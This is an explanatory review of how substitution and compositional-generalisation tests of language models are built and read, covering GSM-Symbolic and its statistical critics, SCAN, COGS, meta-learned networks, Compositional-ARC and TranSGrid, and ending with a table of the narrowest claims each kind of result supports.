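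Three of the 25 pairs contradict the rest. "Voure" means "right" in five sentences, but in a sixth it corresponds to the 6 o'clock position, which is below. "Meanion unclust" should mean "below and to the left", but its English counterpart puts the object above. "Picited" should mean "above", but one pair uses it for north-east. All three errors are among the ten sentences of the form "X is at Y's voure". If the program that generated the test stories makes the same errors, some of the official answers are wrong too.

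A reader could still recover all eight meanings by choosing the majority meaning for each. The prompt is therefore sufficient in principle, but the models have to work out the vocabulary from a prompt that contains errors before they can start on the spatial problem. One-step problems test almost nothing except this vocabulary. Anyone who knows that "absol voure" means "below and to the right" already has the answer, so GPT-4o's score of 0.37 mainly shows that it had not worked out what the words meant.

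The scores on longer problems follow largely from this. A model that interprets one nonce sentence correctly 37% of the time will interpret two in a row correctly about 0.37² = 14% of the time, which is GPT-4o's score on two-step problems. The experiment therefore offers no good evidence that combining the sentences adds difficulty. A second version of the prompt with a correct glossary would separate the ability to learn the words from the ability to combine the sentences. If the one-step scores went back up to 0.99, the original failure would have been in learning words from examples.

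McPheat and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but not with nonce directions, so these results shouldn't be taken as a description of current models.

### An invented world

ORDER also invents the rules. Its world contains familiar objects, coloured blocks of various shapes, sizes and textures, but they follow a made-up physics. For example, red objects are subject to a "Rubescent Decay Field". The complete description is 342,069 tokens long. The main task is to decide in which order a robot can safely pick up two to five objects. The score is the share of object pairs placed in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

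GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.441 on one set of 70 scenes and 0.415 on another of 183 when it had to answer without the rules. The second score is significantly below chance. Sathi and Tiwari infer that the model's prior knowledge of safe handling conflicts with the invented physics. This illustrates the method's main drawback. A model that scores below chance on an invented world may be able to follow rules but keep falling back on the wrong ones.

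Models can still make good guesses about an invented world. ORDER also has 500 multiple-choice questions about its physics, with four options each. Without access to the rules, GPT-4.1 had a weighted score of 70% on these, where random guessing would give 25%. Perhaps the invented names give hints, or some of the wrong options are implausible. It may also matter that Sathi and Tiwari used GPT-4.1 to write the description of the world. Testers need this kind of baseline because a model may be able to guess answers about material it has never read.

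The part of the study closest to a substitution test comes next. Sathi and Tiwari trained three small models on the description, which included the 70 scenes of the first set. The 183 other scenes combine the same properties in new ways. This table has the best of seven training methods for each model:

| Model | Scenes in the description, before → after | New scenes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
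| Mistral 7B | 0.53 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.74 |

The models did about as well on new scenes as on those in the middle column. This is good evidence that they learned something about the rules, because memorising the scenes would have improved only that column. Choosing the best method after seeing the scores exaggerates the gains somewhat. The method clearly matters, since plain training on the text left Mistral at 0.55 and Llama at 0.54 on new scenes, which shows that it was not enough for these models to apply the rules.

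### New names and numbers in arithmetic

Many tests of pretrained models resemble substitution tests but are much less demanding. Changing a problem about Sophie's 31 building blocks to one about Liam's 47 introduces no new concept, because both names and both numbers appear many times in any language model's training data. The variant is a new instance of a familiar problem, so it tests whether the model can solve the problem in general or depends on details of the published version.

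The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They started from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that were probably in many models' training data. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, added conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer, and generated 50 versions of each. This gave 5,000 questions, or 50 complete sets of 100. They then tested 25 models, ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview.

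Each model's scores varied across the 50 sets, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was above the middle of the model's range, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names made relatively little difference. Changing the numbers lowered the scores more and made them more variable, and changing both names and numbers did so even more.

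Two other experiments changed more than the fillers. Adding clauses that required extra calculation lowered the scores, as one would expect. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered them sharply, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark hardly helped.

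Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. They found it especially worrying that new names affected the models' performance at all, because they wouldn't expect this of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used the study as an example of missing statistics. Their first point is that the variation between sets is about what chance would produce. Phi-3.5-mini got 82.1% right on average. If it has that chance of solving each question, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

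√(0.821 × 0.179 / 100) = 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 17 points. The observed 15 is slightly less than that.

This makes the variation unsurprising but doesn't fully answer Mirzadeh and colleagues. If a model either had a perfect method for each template or lacked one, it would get all 50 versions right or all 50 wrong, and its scores wouldn't vary. The variation shows that models solved some versions of a problem and failed on others. It is still unclear why, but Ivanova and colleagues offer a simple explanation, which is that models make arithmetic slips. A model can set up a calculation correctly and then add wrongly, as people do. In their tests, two of the models made more errors in simple addition as the numbers got longer and involved more carrying.

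Their second point concerns the numbers that went into the slots. In one of the original problems, 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls make 62 toys, so there are 14 balls. The template allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 balls. It can't generate the original problem, and nearly all its versions involve larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all three calculations in this problem right:

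| Model | Numbers close to the original | Numbers from the template |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 99.0% | 98.2% |

For Phi-3.5-mini, the difference is 4.5 points, and its total drop from the original problems to the variants was 5.9 points, from 88.0% to 82.1%. If the other templates are like this one, larger numbers could therefore account for much of that drop. For Llama3-8B, they would explain very little of the drop.

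Third, "more than one standard deviation" is not a significance test. If a range of 15 points over 50 sets corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.3, Phi-3.5-mini's drop is 1.8 standard deviations, which is only suggestive for a single model. The gap went in the same direction for 21 of 25 models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all of them answered the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than the variants, for instance because they used smaller numbers, nearly every model would do better on them.

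In a revised version of *GSM-Symbolic*, which lists the critique among its references, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice of numbers. They write that they deliberately kept the ranges close to those in GSM8K, and that the models' arithmetic remains accurate within those ranges.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) contradicts this. It finds that numbers in the variants are systematically larger than in the original problems. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 12 percentage points, far too big to be chance. The study also re-tested 20 open models with an analysis that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. Only half of the models performed significantly differently on the variants than on the original problems, and larger numbers explained the change in roughly half of those. That leaves about five models with a drop that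 needs another explanation, and they failed in different ways.

The 2024 result is partly supported. Some models depended on details of the published problems, and contamination may well be the reason. The evidence doesn't support a general conclusion about language models, let alone the claim that none of them can reason. A model that reasons well but makes arithmetic mistakes would have produced much the same pattern of scores.

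### What has become of the drops

Current models have saturated GSM-Symbolic, so the accuracy drops reported on it describe the models of 2024. Clearly irrelevant remarks also cause few errors now. The remaining errors mostly involve remarks that a sensible reader might take into account. If five of Oliver's kiwis had been rotten instead of small, for example, some people would also leave them out of the count. A wrong answer in such cases may reflect an unclear question more than poor reasoning.

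Saturation is also ambiguous, because the templates have been public since 2024. A developer can't have trained a model on the answers to versions that nobody has generated yet, but the model may have practised these 100 problems extensively with other numbers. Success on fresh versions still shows that it can solve these problems whatever the numbers are. A tester needs new templates as well as new fillers to find out whether it can do the same for problems it hasn't practised.

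## What a pass or a failure shows

People who report a high score on a substitution test usually draw a conclusion about what the model has learned. The argument has three steps:

1. The model gives the right answer for fillers that it has never met in these templates.
2. Only a model with a rule for the whole class of fillers would do that.
3. So the model has the rule.

A careful test can establish the first step. The second is much harder to defend because it requires ruling out every other way of reaching the right answers, including ways the tester hasn't thought of. For example, the training data may contain near-duplicates of the test items, or a test command may have new wording but a result that already appeared in training.

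### New commands with old results

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to carry out sequences of simple operations on six-letter strings, then tested them on new sequences of the same operations. They call two sequences F and F′ equivalent over a set of inputs S if

F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S.

Suppose one sequence keeps only the vowels, picks the most frequent letter and sorts the result. Another picks the most frequent letter, sorts, and then keeps only the vowels. For "banana", both give "a". For "pepper", the first gives "e" and the second gives nothing, because the most frequent letter is a consonant. The two sequences give the same result for every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, so a network trained on the first can answer the second correctly for those strings without knowing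 how the steps combine.

Some of the networks learned only from final outputs, while others also learned to write out each intermediate result. In one experiment, the operations were six random tables that replace each letter with another, so no two sequences were equivalent. The final-output networks scored exactly 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six, while the step-by-step networks were nearly perfect. Pruthi and colleagues then added an operation that does nothing, which made many sequences equivalent, and the final-output networks became nearly perfect too. With the string operations, the final-output networks scored 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did.

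Partial overlap between training and test sequences is enough to inflate a score. For the 4% result, two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on just 1% of strings. When the cut-off was 95%, the networks scored 84% on test sequences classed as having no equivalent in training.

SCAN commands have no separate input, so two commands are equivalent if they have the same output. By this standard, every command in the "jump_0" test has an equivalent in training, whereas none of the withheld "jump" commands does. A network can still fail on commands that have equivalents in training. "Walk right twice and walk right twice" has the same output as "walk around right", but the network that Loula and colleagues trained scored only 2% on "[verb] around right".

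Models trained only on final outputs sometimes succeed. When Patel and colleagues added 100 verbs to SCAN, transformers trained this way got nearly all the withheld "jump" commands right. The difference probably arises because a SCAN output spells out every action, whereas a network that applies one letter table to the result of another has to work out the intermediate string without writing it out. The scores near zero are therefore good evidence about tasks with hidden steps, but not about final-output training in general.

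The effect also appears in a pretrained model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same problems, and very little when it didn't. This difference held even when the function names were replaced by random strings. Real programs differ in many respects, so the researchers don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

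### Models built to pass

A model can also pass because its designers supplied part of the rule. The network in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* has two embeddings for every word, one for the word's identity and one for its role in the sentence. At each step of the output, the role embeddings determine which input word to use, and that word's identity embedding alone determines the action. For "jump twice", the network needs only two steps it has already learned in training. It selects "jump" two times, as it learned to do with "walk" in "walk twice", and turns it into JUMP each time, as it learned from the bare command "jump".

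This network scored 98.8% on the withheld "jump" commands, while the best earlier network in the comparison scored 14.0%. It still had to learn what "twice" does and which words are verbs. The designers also added noise to the embeddings and penalised large values, which leaves little room to record that "jump" is a special case. With the two embeddings but without these measures, the network scored only 14.1%.

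The network didn't have to discover that a word's identity and its role can be handled separately. Li and colleagues built this assumption in, and say openly that they "successfully encoded our prior knowledge to the network". The 98.8% result shows that SCAN's training data are sufficient for a learner that starts with this assumption, but it isn't evidence that a network without the assumption would arrive at it.

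Russin, Jo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional generalization by factorizing alignment and translation*, built a similar network and gave the same explanation for its advantage, that the separation turns one problem outside the training distribution into two problems inside it. When they let the part that chooses the action use information about neighbouring words, the average score on "jump" fell to 42%.

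The assumption is useful beyond SCAN. In the "daxy" translation test, Lake and Baroni's network got one of the eight sentences right. Li and colleagues repeated the test, and their network matched the answer key on five. Its other three answers were also correct French. But neither design helped with longer commands, where the two networks scored 20% and 15%, about the same as ordinary networks. The assumption would also be wrong for idioms such as "kicked the bucket".

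### When a failure is not a missing rule

The argument from a failure is that a model with the rule would get the unseen filler right, so a model that gets it wrong lacks the rule. This argument is valid, but its premise can be false, because a model can have the rule and still make mistakes for other reasons.

A model may fail because the training data contain too little evidence for the rule, or too little variety, as Moisio and colleagues found. A single run may also be unlucky. Russin and colleagues trained their best network 25 times and got a median of 91% on "jump" but a mean of only 78%, because a few runs did very badly.

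The format of the answer is another source of error, and Wu and colleagues measured its effect in their revision of COGS. The original formulas refer to the fourth word of a sentence as "x _ 3", which the network has to write as three separate symbols. The first two carry no information, so Wu and colleagues deleted them everywhere and trained 20 networks of each type on the shorter formulas. For names that had occurred in training only by themselves, the transformer's accuracy in object position rose from 62% to 81%. For names that had occurred only as subjects, it rose from 74% to 92%. (The LSTM did not improve on either case.)

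They suggest that a network that has just written a comma is strongly biased towards writing "x", even where the formula needs a name, because in the training formulas a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most frequent name, only 4,279 times.

The position numbers in the formulas caused trouble with new structures. Training sentences such as "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted" have at most two levels of nesting, while test sentences have between three and twelve. Deeper sentences are longer, so their formulas contain position numbers that never appear in training. Wu and colleagues joined training examples into longer ones, which introduced the high numbers without deeper nesting. Both types of network then scored far above the best published results. Moving some modified objects to the front of their sentences raised the transformer's score on modified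 subjects from 0% to 19%, although the training data still contained no modified subject.

One of the paper's reviewers worried that researchers might keep reformatting the answers until their models succeed. Wu and colleagues reply that this is harmless as long as the meaning of the formulas stays the same. That seems right for a test of whether a model understands sentences, but it doesn't fully explain away the networks' original failures. The networks scored nearly 100% on ordinary test sentences in the original notation, so they could write it, but they couldn't use it in new combinations. A learner with a general rule for the notation would have managed that too. The failures therefore show that the networks lacked some rule, though not necessarily a rule about meaning.

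The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, also removes an advantage of the old notation. It assigns the numbers at random and accepts any consistent renumbering, so a network can no longer copy them from the word order. On modified subjects, LSTMs scored 13% and transformers 5%. These scores are still very low, so the notation cannot be the only cause of the failures.

### Comparing networks with people

Step two of the argument from a failure also assumes that anyone who has the rule would score close to 100%. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this by giving people a task much like SCAN. The 25 participants saw 14 short phrases in an invented language, each shown with the row of coloured discs it meant. If "dax" means a red disc, for instance, "dax fep" means three red discs. The participants then had to produce the discs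 for ten new phrases, with the examples still on the screen.

The network had to do the same from the same examples. It was an ordinary transformer trained by an unusual method, meta-learning. It practised on 100,000 small languages rather than one, each with its own words and rules, and had to answer new phrases in each from a few examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

| | People | Network |
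|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turn each word into one disc | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Lake and Baroni trained the network on examples that included the kinds of wrong answers people gave, at about the same rate. The figures also come from the most systematic of ten runs. The network from that run got every phrase right when it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling from its probabilities. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that people did the task without any comparable training.

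The human participants had passed attention checks and still got about one answer in five wrong, so a network that scores 80% on such a task may well have learned the rules as thoroughly as they had. The comparison does not support the same conclusion about a network that scores 0.08% on "jump".

The same kind of training nearly solved the lexical tests in the older benchmarks. Lake and Baroni repeatedly exchanged the meanings of words during training, which reduced the error rate to 0.22% on SCAN's withheld "jump" commands and 0.87% on the 18 lexical cases of COGS. But the error rate was 100% on longer SCAN commands and the three structural cases of COGS.

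### What practice on many languages teaches

These results support two explanations. The network may have learned how to infer rules from examples, or it may have practised so many kinds of rule that a "new" language is just a familiar one with different words. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had reserved for validation. In 178 of them, all three rules had already occurred together in a practice language. Only one language contained a type of rule absent from practice. A transformer trained the same way scored 95% on these languages, which is a good result for learning new words but little evidence about learning new rules.

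Willkomm and colleagues then changed one property at a time. When a rule's output was one of its arguments, a type that never occurs in practice, the transformer scored 0%. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 65% as phrases grew from two words to eight, all lengths within the practised range. It sometimes answered both parts of a two-rule chain correctly but failed on the chain itself.

A model that has learned the rules could still do worse on longer answers, as people do. But length doesn't explain all the errors. Willkomm and colleagues tested a rule that reverses the order of its two arguments, comparing phrases of exactly seven words. The transformer got 74% to 78% right when one argument was a single word, and 36% to 51% when both were longer. A learner with the rule "put the second part first" would have no obvious reason to do worse when both parts are longer than one word.

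They conclude that the network recombines practised pieces rather than abstracting the rules. The evidence for this is fairly strong for networks trained in this way. Lake and Baroni themselves wrote that the method works only when a new language resembles the practice languages, although they also reported that their best run could infer some rules it had not practised. Willkomm and colleagues add that behaviour can show that a rule is missing but can never prove that one is present. To prove that, researchers would have to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and show that it predicts the network's answers.

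The method carries over from words to pictures. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, used small grids with coloured objects. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down a cell, green objects flip over, and objects that share a grid with a certain grey shape grow upwards. Twelve solved examples show these cues singly and in pairs, and the test object has all three. A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained on more than 80,000 such puzzles, got 87% right on average across four ways of dividing the data. Its training had not included the three-way combinations of changes used in the test.

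Most of this success depended on the pairs. Accuracy was still 75% when Mondorf and colleagues left out the single-cue examples, but without the pairs it was 21% and varied widely between splits of the data. The network was good at extending combinations from two changes to three, but much less reliable at combining single changes.

Three general-purpose language models from 2024 and early 2025 scored below 3% on these puzzles. One of them, o3-mini, got 64% right when the examples showed the full three-way combination, but only 0.5% when it had to work the combination out. The comparison with the small network is unequal because that network had practised this exact type of puzzle. Two language models specialised in grid puzzles went from below 1% to 74% and 78% after further training on the solved examples in the test puzzles. Practice with the task evidently matters far more here than model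 size.

### From one family of templates to a general ability

Researchers often treat a score on SCAN or COGS as a general measure of systematic generalisation. If it were, a model that did well on one such test should tend to do well on the others. Sun and colleagues ranked six types of model on each of 18 tests, drawn from SCAN, COGS and two collections of database questions. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

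The average agreement between two different tests was 0.22. If there are no ties, this means two tests ranked about 61% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Repeating the same test with other seeds gave an agreement of 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests reached 0.7, the threshold for high agreement, and several of those included an ordinary random split.

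Different tests on the same data agreed more on average (0.38) than tests that withheld the same kind of thing, such as longer inputs, from different data (0.32). Questions written by people gave more consistent rankings (0.54) than artificial sentences did (0.22). Results on SCAN were the least predictive of results on the other datasets. Even within SCAN, T5 did very well on the withheld "jump" commands but got only 14% of the longer commands right.

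Six types of model is a small sample, and a test on which most of them score near zero will rank them almost arbitrarily. Sun and colleagues looked for a link between the disagreement and very hard or very easy tests, and found none. A larger and more varied set of models might still show a common ability behind the tests, but the present evidence doesn't justify using one test as a substitute for the rest.

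SCAN-like tests also share the limitation that the parts of a command hardly affect one another. "Jump" contributes JUMP wherever it occurs. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a task called TranSGrid in which the parts do interact. The model sees two boards of 36 digits and must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move may shift a row, swap two columns or rotate a block of four cells, so a later move can undo or hide part of an earlier one.

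They trained seven transformers on 30 million examples. These are the results for the largest:

| Test | Solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out items | 79.6% |
| Items with interacting moves | 55.3% |
| The hardest third of those items (9 to 12 moves) | 15.8% |
| Moves confined to separate parts of the board | 78.4% |
| All moves but the last supplied | 65.3% |

The gap between the first two rows also appeared on solutions no longer than those in training, so length alone can't explain it. Separating the moves removed almost all of the gap, which is good evidence that interaction between the moves made the items hard. Qi and colleagues say that supplying all but the last move had a similar effect, but this holds only if the model has eight attempts per item. With one attempt, the model still scored 14 points lower than it did on ordinary items.

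Whether the model lacked a general ability is less clear. Qi and colleagues built the difficult items around twelve short combinations of moves that largely cancel out. The ordinary test came from the same procedure as the training data, where such combinations are probably much rarer. Part of the gap may therefore come from unfamiliarity, and more training examples with interacting moves might reduce it. Either way, the 79.6% poorly predicted how the model would do once the moves affected one another.

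### The narrowest supported claims

| Result | Narrowest claim that it supports |
|---|---|
| Pass, with the same answer as for the primitive | The model treats the variant like the primitive in these templates. |
| Pass, with a new answer that has an equivalent in training | The model can connect a new command with a result it has learned. |
| Pass, with no equivalent in training | The model can extend what it knows about other fillers to this kind of filler in these templates. |
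| Pass by a network with a built-in separation of word and structure | The training data are sufficient for a learner that starts with that assumption. |
| Pass after practice on many small languages | The model can use new words with the kinds of rule it has practised. |
| Failure on the same words in familiar positions too | The model has trouble with the words, and the test says nothing about the rule. |
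| Failure in one notation, success in another with the same meaning | The model can't reliably extend its use of the first notation. |
| Failure only in new positions, in most runs, with sufficient training data and a workable notation | This training method doesn't reliably produce a rule that covers these fillers. |
| Success with one family of templates, failure with another | The model's ability doesn't extend to the second family. |

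Every claim in the table depends on having enough variants and training runs. A pass by a pretrained model also doesn't show how the model learned to do the task.
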